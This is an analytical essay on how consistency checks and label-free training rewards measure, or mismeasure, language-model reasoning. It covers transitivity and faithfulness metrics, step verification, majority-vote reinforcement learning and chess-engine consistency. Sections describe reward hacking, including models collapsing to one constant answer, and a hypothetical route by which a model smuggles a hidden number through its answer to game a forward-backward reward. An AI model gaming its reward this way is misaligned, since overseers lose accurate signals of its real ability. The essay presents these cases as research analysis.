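| Argument | Basic score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| A > B, B > C, therefore A > C | 33% | 32% |
| A > B, B > C, therefore C > A | 67% | 48% |
| Flawless linear chain of average length (6.4 steps) | 31% | 43% |
| "x equals x", five times | 100% | 100% |

The first argument is a valid transitive inference, but its adjusted score is almost exactly the 32.2% that Sahoo and colleagues take as a sign of frequent logical violations. The second argument ends in a cyclic triple, yet it scores higher because its last step starts from C, where the previous step ended. Neither version of the score checks whether the relation is transitive or whether the conclusion follows. The paper defines the set of all links that follow from the stated ones, but its scores don't use it.

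No informative argument of three or more steps can reach 100% on the basic score. The third step would have to start where both the first and second steps ended. Since the second step must also start where the first ended, it would start and end at the same item. The same is true of every step between the first and the last.

A low density of links is normal in real solutions. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) had five models solve AIME problems and name the earlier steps that each new step relied on. It then divided the number of links by the number of pairs of steps, as the basic score does. Among solutions that reached the correct answer and used every step, the average density was 13% to 20%, depending on the model. In a separate set of verified solutions, harder problems had sparser links, because a long solution often splits into parts that join only near the end.

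### Robustness without correct answers

The robustness score combines four quantities. Let ΔEM be the drop in exactly correct answers when the researchers alter the questions, and ΔCoT the drop in matches with the reference reasoning. S and J measure how similar the model's output stays in meaning and in words. The score, which the authors limit to the range from 0 to 1, is

0.3(1 − ΔEM) + 0.3(1 − ΔCoT) + 0.2S + 0.2J.

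A model that is always wrong cannot lose accuracy, so both drops are zero and it scores at least 0.6. For questions with shuffled words, the published score is 0.7416, of which the first two terms contribute 0.602 and the two similarity measures 0.140. The apparent robustness therefore comes mostly from accuracy that was already too low to fall much.

The score can also rank a good model below a useless one. Suppose one model answers 95% of the original questions and 85% of the altered ones correctly, while another answers none in either version. If the other terms of their scores are equal, the first model scores 0.03 lower.

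### Any change counts as an adjustment

To test sensitivity to numbers, the researchers changed quantities or years in the questions and counted any change in the model's final answer as a successful adjustment, whether or not the new answer was correct. Qwen3-0.6B succeeded 99.9% of the time, but a model that named a random person each time would do about as well, because its two answers would almost always differ.

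Some changes should not affect the answer. In the passage about Twitter, Dorsey steps down in November 2021, so moving the end of the period from 2020 to 2019 does not change the expected answer. A model that correctly repeats its answer in such a case gets no credit.

The paper describes these results as compelling evidence of brittle reasoning, but its figures do not support this. The structure of the reasoning changed in 99.1% of pairs, which also counts as a success. Only the third figure, 67.7%, suggests a weakness. The text defines it as the share of cases in which the new value appears in the reasoning, but the formula counts any difference between the two chains of thought. The formula cannot have produced 67.7%, because it would count every change in structure and so give at least 99.1%. If the description in the text is right, the model left the new value out of its reasoning in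 about a third of cases, which would be worth investigating.

### Faithfulness from keywords

The paper also rates how faithful the model's explanations are to the process behind its answers. An explanation starts with 1 point and gains another for each of four features: it repeats at least 30% of the question's keywords, it contains the model's answer, its consecutive steps share enough words, and it includes a word such as "because" or "therefore". The average score was 4.32 out of 5.

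The explanation "Multiply 17 by 24. 17 by 24 is 398 because 17 by 24 is 398" earns all 5 points, although the product is wrong and the reasoning is circular. The score has a reported correlation of 0.83 with human ratings of 200 explanations, so it may predict how faithful an explanation seems to readers. But the ratings and the score are both based only on the text, not on evidence about the process inside the model.

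### What the authors concede

Sahoo and colleagues tested a single small model and acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models or to other areas of mathematics. They call the transitivity and backward-consistency scores rule-based approximations, not general measures of logical entailment, and recommend adding symbolic solvers and formal verification. They submitted the paper in November 2025 and labeled it initial work. It was still in its first version in January 2026, and there seems to be no published reply.

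These concessions are fair but understate the problem. The same formulas would still give a contradiction a higher transitivity score than a valid inference if they were applied to a larger model or to real mathematical problems. The results are therefore not evidence of how well Qwen3-0.6B reasons.

### The revenue problem, tested by its answers

The paper's revenue problem shows how to measure all four properties on the answers instead of the reasoning text. Suppose a model adds growth rates instead of compounding them, so it treats three years of 15% growth as 45% and gets a final revenue of $290 million.

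A forward-backward test hides the 15% and supplies the model's answer, 290. If the model uses the same rule in reverse, it calculates that 290 is 45% more than 200, divides by three and recovers 15%, so the wrong answer passes the test.

The tester can catch the mistake by splitting the period into single years. The tester asks for the revenue after one year, then uses each answer as the starting revenue for the next question. The model's rule is correct for a single year, so it gives $230 million, $264.5 million and about $304 million. The last figure contradicts its three-year answer of $290 million, which the tester can see without an answer key.

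To test sensitivity to numbers, the tester changes the rate to 20% and calculates the new answer with a program. The correct answer is $345.6 million. A model using the faulty rule answers $320 million, which is wrong but still meets the original score's requirement that the answer change. The tester should also change irrelevant details, such as the company's name, and require the answer to stay the same.

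Robustness is then the share of problems the model gets right in both the original and the reworded version, a measure Jiang and Zhai used for their ordering problems. A model that is always wrong scores zero. To test transitivity, the tester can ask which of two companies will have the higher revenue, repeat the question for every pair among several companies, and count the cyclic triples.

These measures do not locate the step at which a solution goes wrong. Finding that step requires checking the reasoning itself, and there are better ways to do that than counting words. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, sorts the existing measures by four criteria. Roughly, groundedness is whether a step fits the given information, validity is whether it is free of errors, coherence is whether the earlier steps prepare for it, and utility is whether it helps to reach the answer.

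### Checking intermediate values with code

*DEDUCE* (Pandey, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers in a model's solution with numbers from a program. The researchers start with a grade-school word problem from GSM8K. A language model turns the solution into a template and a short Python program, and the researchers keep the problem only if the two agree and give the right answer. They then put new numbers into the problem and run the program to get the correct value at every step.

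The model under test receives the problem and the first k correct steps, and continues from there. The score, deductive consistency, is

DedCons(k, l) = (problems in which the model gets the value l steps further on) ÷ (all problems).

Varying k shows how well the model handles more given information, and varying l shows how well it handles longer derivations. Separating the two matters because each step the researchers supply also shortens the remaining work.

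As the number of steps a model had to derive rose from one to five, deductive consistency fell by 15% to 30%. The number of steps it was given in advance made little difference, although the problems were too short to test more than seven. Calculation mistakes were more common than logical ones, so a model may choose valid steps and still lose accuracy over a long solution because it occasionally makes a calculation mistake.

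Pandey and colleagues started with 1,000 problems and kept only the 165 for which all the models' solutions passed their checks, including a correct final answer. They take the models' 100% scores on these original problems, at every length, as a sign of memorization, but the scores are largely a result of this selection. Scores would probably fall somewhat on new versions even without memorization, since a model that sometimes makes mistakes will not succeed every time on problems chosen for its earlier success. The new numbers can also make a problem strange, for example by giving a week 97 days.

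The scores are also noisy. The paper reports a decline of 0.12 for the same small Qwen model in one comparison and 0.06 in another, so small differences between models mean little.

The method can also underrate a valid solution. The program contains only the quantities that one solution uses, and a model that solves the problem another way may never calculate them. To check for this, the researchers measure how much the quantities in the two solutions overlap, and they report that the overlap was high. It would probably be lower for competition problems, which often have several different solutions.

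### Linking each step to its premises

Another approach checks whether each step follows from the earlier steps it relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, reject word overlap because it fails to capture logical soundness. They have a language model identify each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps enough to verify it. A model then checks each step for mistakes using only those premises, so that irrelevant text cannot interfere.

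With the links, a checker can distinguish two kinds of faulty step. If a solution states that 40 × 2 = 90 and then that 90 + 18 = 108, the first step is itself wrong. The second adds correctly but relies on a false premise, so the researchers call it an accumulation error. A word-overlap score cannot make this distinction, and a check of the final answer shows only that something went wrong.

The table gives the share of steps that two models classified correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. In each cell, the first figure is for a model that saw the whole solution so far, and the second is for one that saw only the premises it had identified.

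| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% → 88.8% | 95.8% → 94.2% |
| Mistake of its own | 60.9% → 75.3% | 48.2% → 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% → 57.5% | 13.2% → 44.9% |

The method found many more errors, but it also flagged more correct steps as wrong. It improved most on accumulation errors, partly because a program finds these by following the links once the model has marked the original mistake. GPT-4o still missed more than half of them.

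A weak model can do more harm than good as a checker. When Llama 3.1 8B checked correct solutions to problems from MATH, its accuracy fell from 90.6% with the full text to 51.0% with only the premises. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that errors they had inserted were easier to detect than a model's own errors, so tests with artificial errors overestimate how well checkers detect real ones.

The answer key came from a third model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with its premises in 4 of them and with its error labels in 5.

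### Unused steps

Zhang and colleagues use similar links for a different purpose. They call a solution logically closed if every step except the last is used in a later step, and they call the reasoning perfect if the final answer is also correct. On the 2025 AIME, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the correct answer in 52.4% of attempts but achieved perfect reasoning in only 17.0%. With extended thinking, the figures rose to 64.0% and 35.9%.

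The gap does not measure invalid reasoning. A student who solves an equation and then tries another method that leads nowhere has an unused step, but the solution may still be sound. A closed solution can also contain false steps. In the solution to the reflected-point problem, each step used the result of the one before and the final answer was correct, so it would count as perfect reasoning under this definition, even though the method was wrong.

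### Handing the steps to a logic solver

Once a reasoning step is translated into logic, a solver can determine whether it follows without relying on a language model's judgment. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do the translation. The solver, Z3, then checks whether the earlier steps imply the new one or contradict it. If they do neither, the language model looks for a premise in the source text or in common sense that would complete the argument. If it finds none, the step counts as ungrounded.

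In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model has to decide whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" follows from his birth year and the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step "Charlie is at most 15" would be unsupported, but it would not contradict this premise, since a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The paper wrongly calls it a contradiction. A solver that applied the formulas exactly would distinguish an unsupported step from a contradictory one, which is an advantage over a human reader or a model that judges the text by its general sense.

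The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning about logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The table shows how many chains of thought passed and how often the final answer was correct.

| Task | Passed | Correct among those that passed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
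| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass was strong evidence of a correct answer for the puzzles but added little for the biomedical questions. Most chains failed, including many with correct answers. A chain can fail because a step was wrong, its premise was missing, or the translation did not work.

A pass also depends on the premises that the language model supplied, because the solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from them. A second model judged most of the commonsense premises acceptable, from 83.9% in tax law to 93.0% for the biomedical questions.

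None of these tasks is mathematical, but comparisons are easy to express in this kind of logic. Given A > B and B > C, a solver accepts A > C and rejects C > A, whereas the word-based transitivity score ranks C > A higher.

### A valid text and the process behind it

Even an exact check of every step covers only the written text, and a model may reach its answer in another way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests this with grade-school problems whose written steps a program can verify. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. In one experiment, models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid solution, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems similar to those in training. The paper therefore cautions that invalid steps do not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

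Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure the gap between text and process directly. A language model first identifies which earlier steps support each later one. The researchers then calculate how strongly the tested model's prediction of a step depends on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much the remaining steps add (D₁). Their score for unfaithfulness is

D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂).

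The score is zero if the model relies only on the steps that the text presents as support. To test the score, researchers told a Qwen model that an expert had endorsed a particular answer and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH problems, the score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, as it should if the model relied on the hint. The score for the whole solution did not rise.

The unfaithfulness scores had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct. On MATH, for example, the score for the final answer was slightly higher when the Qwen model was right, while on a set of factual questions it was higher when the model was wrong.

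## When consistency becomes the training target

Agreement among a model's answers is evidence that they are correct because an ordinary model's wrong answers tend to vary. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and gives the same answer every time on 90% of those but on only 20% of the ones it gets wrong. Then 54% of all questions have a stable correct answer and 8% have a stable wrong one, so a stable answer is correct 87% of the time. If training makes every answer stable without correcting any, a stable answer is correct only 60% of the time, and consistency no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

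Majority voting and FOBAR use consistency to choose among answers without changing the model. The problem arises when researchers use consistency to train it.

### A model that always answers 7

In reinforcement learning, a program scores each of a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematical answers, computing this score, called the reward, normally requires an answer key. Without one, researchers can reward agreement. The model answers a question several times, and answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, while the others get 0.

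Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times, giving 398 six times and the correct 408 four times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. Common training methods compare each reward with the average for the question, here 0.6. Training therefore makes 398 more likely, because its reward is 0.4 above the average, and 408 less likely, because its reward is 0.6 below. Rewards based on an answer key would have the opposite effect.

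Suppose a model answers 7 to every question. Its ten answers to each question agree, so they all earn the maximum reward of 1, even though the model is right only when the correct answer is 7. Every reward equals the average, so training doesn't move the model away from 7. A model that tries to solve hard problems earns less. If 60% of its attempts at a problem give the most common answer, its average reward is 0.6. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

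A linked question, such as one asking for the result divided by 17, would reveal the model's inconsistency, but the reward compares only answers to the same question.

### Early gains, then the answer 1

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling 32 answers to each question. The model improved at first. With each of three training sets, its average accuracy on three separate competition sets roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the training sets, MATH and old AIME problems, it did about as well as a model trained with the answer key.

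These gains are possible because the most common answer is often correct even when many single attempts are wrong. Training on agreement makes single attempts more likely to produce that answer.

The third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached, then collapsed as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question, along with some incoherent text. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8), the model began a sensible solution before training but afterward wrote "espionage" and the answer 1.

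A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On MATH, the smaller model collapsed when training went through the problems more than twice. But when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its repeated answers to almost every problem came to agree, and it kept its accuracy. They suggest that once the answers to each of so few problems agree, the model has no more reward to gain, whereas a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing it toward a single answer that earns reward on all of them.

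Several changes to training prevented the collapse. One was to stop at peak accuracy, and an answer key for only 1% of the problems was enough to locate that peak. Another was to collect the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, so that a model that always answers 7 earns a reward only where the stored answer is 7. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, though the stored answers are still wrong wherever the original model's majority was wrong. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse during three passes through them.

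### Rewards that follow the model's confidence

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured how such rewards go wrong. For G answers to a question, let rᵢ be the reward that answer i received and rᵢ* the reward it would have received with the answer key. The noise is the average error:

noise = (1/G) × Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|.

If the majority answer is correct, the noise is zero. If it is wrong, the noise is the share of answers that match the majority plus the share that are correct. For 17 × 24, where the majority answer is 398 and the correct answer is 408, that is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so every reward is wrong. Under a softer rule, each answer's reward is its share of the votes, which is 0.6 for 398 and 0.4 for 408. The noise falls to 0.6, but training still favors 398.

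Two further measures describe how closely the rewards follow the model's own preferences, and whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or fail to reward right ones. To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic, using correct rewards to which they added errors of each kind. More noise lowered the accuracy the model could reach, and enough of it made training collapse. With the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model toward mistakes instead of only weakening the push toward correct answers.

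In the label-free methods tested, errors accumulated during training, and more and more of them were the more harmful kind, rewards for wrong answers. A model that is confident in a mistake rewards it, which makes the model more confident.

As a remedy, they train several models, pool their answers to set the rewards, and merge the models into one at the end. This did 6.2% better than the best method in which a model rewards only itself, and 3.6% worse than training with the answer key. Pooling can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

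### Rewordings and a second vote

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question in two wordings and uses the majority answer to one wording to reward the answers to the other. If the original wording mostly produces 398 and the rewording mostly produces 408, the method rewards 408 on the original and 398 on the rewording. A mistake that depends on the wording therefore does not reinforce itself, as it would if each wording's majority answer were used to reward that same wording. But if both wordings mostly produce 398, the method rewards 398 on both. A model that always answers 7 still earns full reward, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that such solutions become harder to reach. In a second version, the majority answers come from a copy of the model that is updated more slowly.

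They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 79.8% with a simple vote, 81.2% with rewordings and 82.6% with the answer key. On GSM8K, it scored 93.7% with rewordings and 87.3% with the answer key. Most of the apparent 66-point gain from rewordings on GSM8K probably comes from how they prompted or graded the model, not from better mathematics. They reported only 27.8% for the untrained model, whereas *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured 88.3% for the same model.

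Du and colleagues developed the two-stage vote. The model first answers a question several times as usual. The program then makes a temporary copy of the model, adjusts it to make its most confident word choices less likely, and collects a second set of answers. If p₀ and p₁ are an answer's shares in the two sets, its score is their harmonic mean:

2p₀p₁ ÷ (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose 398 falls from 60% to 10% in the second set, while 408 rises from 40% to 50%. Their scores are 0.17 and 0.44, so 408 wins and earns the full reward of 1. 398, which won the first vote, still earns 0.5.

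The second vote cannot correct a model that has already collapsed to a single answer. If all the first answers are 7, every other answer has p₀ = 0 and so scores zero, however common it is in the second set. 7 then wins if it appears even once in the second set.

Du and colleagues compared the methods after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight benchmarks, six of them mathematical.

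| Model | Untrained | Simple vote | Rewordings | Slower copy | Two-stage vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 27.3 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

The two-stage vote beat the simple vote by 3.6 points on the Llama model but by only 1.0 and 0.7 on the Qwen models. On AIME 2024, training with the answer key raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 12.5% to 20.4%, while the two-stage vote raised it to 14.7% and the simple vote to 14.4%. Label-free methods should struggle most on hard benchmarks like this one, because the most common answer is less likely to be correct on harder problems.

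### Rewarding the recovery of a hidden number

A forward-backward reward is harder to game than a reward for agreement, because the hidden number varies from question to question. A model that always answers 7 earns the reward only when the hidden number is 7.

She, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained models with such a reward in *DuPO*. The model's final answer earns the reward if it leads back to the hidden number in a forward-backward test. To select backward questions, they sampled answers from two Qwen models and kept a question only if exactly one of those answers led to the hidden number. This makes it likely that only one answer fits, but does not guarantee that it is correct.

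On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.4%. On three of the sets, the gain was 7.5 points with question selection and 2.1 without it. These figures are less precise than they look. The paper describes them as averages over 32 attempts, but the scores of its four main models are all multiples of one thirtieth or one fortieth, which suggests that each model tried each problem only once. If so, Qwen3-4B's improvement amounts to eight more correct answers out of 130.

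The training records are better evidence that the reward tracked correctness. As the untuned Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the forward-backward reward, its forward accuracy on the training questions rose from 15.2% to 56.5%. In another comparison, it improved about as quickly over 600 steps as a model trained with the answer key, and both reached about 35% on the test problems.

Like FOBAR, the reward can still favor a wrong rule that the model also applies in reverse. One of the paper's problems asks for the product of two sides of a triangle, AB × AC. The circle through the triangle's corners has radius 13, and the circle inside it has radius 6. Under the problem's conditions, the product is 6 times the two radii, or 6 × 13 × 6 = 468. When She and colleagues supplied 468, the model recovered a hidden radius in 69.1% of attempts. When they supplied the wrong answers 108 and 312, it never did.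 But a model that used 4 instead of 6 as the multiplier in both directions would get 4 × 13 × 6 = 312, recover either radius from it, and earn full reward. Training on this reward can therefore make the two directions agree either by correcting the forward rule or by making the backward rule wrong in the same way.

### Carrying the hidden number in the text

The model could also pass the hidden number to itself through its forward reasoning. In the problem about Kylar's glasses, the correct total is $64 and the hidden number is the 60 in "60%". If the backward question included the forward reasoning, the model could copy the 60 from it, whether the reasoning was right or wrong. DuPO prevents this by passing on only the final answer.

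But the final answer can also pass along the hidden number. The model could recover a hidden 60 without solving either problem by answering 60 instead of 64, then repeating the answer the program supplies in the backward problem. If it could not predict which number the program would hide, it could combine all three numbers in the question (16, 5 and 60) into the answer 160560 and later pick out the missing one. Selecting questions in advance would not prevent this, because the selection uses answers from before training.

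She and colleagues report no such case, and the rise in forward accuracy is evidence against it in their experiment. One safeguard would be to have a competent model that isn't being trained solve the backward problem. Given a total of $60, that model would calculate 50% instead of 60%, so the false answer would receive no reward.

Some round trips leave more room for hidden messages. In *R-C2*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) start with a candidate answer about a web page, chart or other image. The model writes a question that would produce that answer, then answers the question from the image or from a text version. It earns a reward for returning to the original answer. Because the model writes the question, it could include the answer in it. In the experiments, however, the model generated all the questions before training began, so it could not learn to do this during training.

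The question may not fit the answer even without a hidden message. In one published example, a map highlights Arizona, Louisiana and West Virginia, and the candidate answer is West Virginia. The model generated a question about which state contains the highest point shown on the map. Arizona's highest point is more than twice as high as West Virginia's, so the reward would favor a false answer. Accuracy still improved by up to 7.6 points on benchmarks that combine images and text.

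Training for backward reasoning does not have to reward agreement. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* rewards the model for correct answers, the right format, and choosing the direction that a separate classifier labels suitable. The correctness reward requires an answer key, but the model does not earn it by passing along the hidden number in a code.

### Fine-tuning that made errors more uniform

Training can also make a model more consistent without rewarding consistency. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (2026), Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University trained two models on correct Python programs for GSM8K problems. In one version of the training data, variables replaced the names and numbers. They tested the models on 1,121 original problems and 6,701 variants with different numbers, which the same program should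 solve.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent when it answered by writing a program. The trained model learned from problems with variables.

| Test | Originals, before → after | Variants, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 → 88.2 | 69.2 → 74.6 | 14.4 → 13.7 |
| MATH | 82.5 → 81.3 | 61.6 → 59.9 | 20.9 → 21.5 |

On GSM8K, the model became more consistent. The number of problems it solved in their original form but failed in at least one variant fell from 569 to 348. It also solved fewer variants of problems it had failed in their original form. Yet the accuracy gap between originals and variants shrank by less than one percentage point.

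Some of the remaining errors became more uniform. In a count that ignored rounding mistakes, the number of problems that a model got wrong in the original and in every variant rose from 20 to 48 for Llama and from 158 to 204 for Mistral-7B. These failures count as agreement, as do the ordering problems that models got wrong in both wordings.

Llama's accuracy rose by about 5 points on both the originals and the variants of GSM8K, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they summarize the result as consistency without correctness. The gap between originals and variants also seems to narrow more, from roughly 8 points to 5, if rounding mistakes are forgiven. Accuracy did not improve on MATH, which the training data did not cover, and consistency did not improve when the models reasoned in ordinary language instead of programs. With a chain of thought, Llama still solved 584 GSM8K originals but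 failed at least one variant of each, compared with 611 before training.

The gap is partly an artifact of errors in the answer key. The researchers estimate that about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have wrong answers in the key, so even a perfect solver would appear to do worse on the variants. They report that removing these items changed the gaps only modestly.

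## What a failure and a pass each show about computation

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from consistency checks, depending on the result. The argument from failure runs as follows:

1. A system that computes by valid rules gives answers that satisfy the property, such as transitivity.
2. This model's answers violate the property.
3. Therefore this model does not compute by valid rules.

The argument from success runs the other way:

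1. Only a system that computes by valid rules would give answers this consistent.
2. This model gives answers this consistent.
3. Therefore this model computes by valid rules.

Each conclusion follows if its premises are true. Testers can usually determine what the model answered, so the doubtful part of each argument is its first premise, which links consistent answers to valid rules.

### How a valid method can fail

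A solver with a valid method can still make mistakes. If it gets each comparison right with probability p = 0.98 and its errors are independent, a fraction p(1 − p) of its triples, or about 2%, will be cyclic. Over 20 separate triples, it has about a one in three chance of producing at least one cyclic triple. Valid rules guarantee consistent answers only when the solver applies them without error, so a single failure matters less than how often the model fails.

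The questions also have to be fair. With a vague relation such as "north of", "no" can be the correct answer in both orders, and a backward problem may be harder than the forward one.

A model may also use different methods for different wordings. A stable disagreement between the answers shows that at least one method is faulty, but the other may be sound. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same small calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of the multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. Given its score in code, the low score in words is better evidence that it handles word problems badly than that it cannot multiply.

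In such cases, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure need not count against a capacity if something other than the capacity's absence explains it better.

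That is reasonable, but it makes any failure easy to excuse. An excuse should count only if it predicts something. For example, if the format caused the failure, changing the format should remove it.

### A superhuman chess engine that contradicts itself

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) for the player to move. Nobody knows the right score for most positions, so Fluri and colleagues looked for pairs of positions that must have the same or nearly the same score. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.

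| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because it takes the largest difference among several versions of each board.

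Large contradictions were rare, but rotating or mirroring a position sometimes changed the estimated winning chances by as much as 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

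They also searched for failures instead of sampling boards at random. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising candidates, looked for boards that Leela scored most inconsistently. Score differences above 0.75 turned up on 0.01% of random boards and on 0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08% of the boards from the algorithm's three runs. But differences above 0.05 were more common on random boards, at 15.0% against about 9% for the algorithm. A failure rate therefore depends on how the tester picks the questions, and a low rate on random questions does not mean that bad failures are hard to find.

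Leela estimates the value of a position and has no exact method for calculating it, so the argument from failure reaches a conclusion about Leela that is true in the strict sense. But Leela is very good at chess, so the lack of an exact method does not imply that it plays badly.

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, is a more direct counterexample to the premise. It searches a set number of moves ahead and skips lines that seem unpromising. A search that followed every line to the end of the game would give equivalent positions the same value. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, confirmed an earlier finding that Stockfish gives equivalent positions different values when it searches only ten single moves ahead. They traced most of these inconsistencies to the order in which the program searches moves. Transforming the board changes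 that order, so a limited search explores different lines.

Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games, and Martin and colleagues report that for any given position the contradictions disappear beyond some depth. Stockfish still contradicted itself at a depth of 20 on a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, giving White a slight advantage and then giving Black a decisive one after the sides were swapped. So a procedure that would be valid if run to completion can fail a consistency check when it has to stop early.

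Language models can also run out of tokens before they answer. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B up to 24,000 tokens to reason about who stands in front of whom. When it finished both versions of a problem, its answers agreed 99.9% of the time. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowered the agreement rate to 75.4%.

Language models do far worse than the engines on chess positions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless boards and the same boards rotated 180 degrees. Each model scored the two versions within three pawns of each other on at most 10.6% of pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal.

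Some pairs were not exactly equivalent, because 223 of the original boards still allowed castling and the turned boards did not. But Stockfish had scored both versions of every pair within 0.8 pawns of each other, so castling cannot explain such large differences. Leela and the language models all violate the same rule, and they differ only in how often and by how much.

### How an invalid method can pass

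Consistent answers can come from a simple rule that has little to do with the right one. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and then for versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. In only 5% of cases, the model denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the record was worse. They suggest that the model did well because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple and mostly consistent rule.

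The scalar ranks and endpoint shortcuts of ordering problems work in the same way, and training can produce consistent answers directly.

Familiarity with a type of question can also produce a perfect score. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers to ordering problems that used various relations, but never "in front of" or "behind". The trained versions scored 100% on the relations they had practiced. On "in front of" problems in their original wording, they scored 54.5% to 56.4%, compared with 55.6% before training. Testing only the practiced relations would have missed that the models had not learned to order things in general.

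Passing one kind of consistency check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Strong contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs. But contradictions between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

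Finally, a model can repeat a mistake reliably. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models of various sizes questions about science and trivia, and looked for errors that a model repeated in all of 15 further attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. A method that relied on variation between attempts did no better than chance at telling repeated errors from correct answers. The study did not cover mathematics, where the balance between repeated and varying errors could differ.

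### The odds after 20 triples

Consistency checks provide evidence of varying strength, so they don't justify the certainty in either argument. A tester can measure that strength by comparing how probable a result is under each explanation. Suppose a model's comparisons have three possible explanations. A solver uses a valid method and avoids a loop in 98% of triples. A guesser avoids one in 75%. A ranking heuristic gives each item a fixed number, perhaps the wrong one, and never produces a loop. The table shows how likely each is to produce a given number of loops in 20 independent triples.

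| Loops in 20 triples | Solver | Guesser | Ranking heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 20.2% | 0% |

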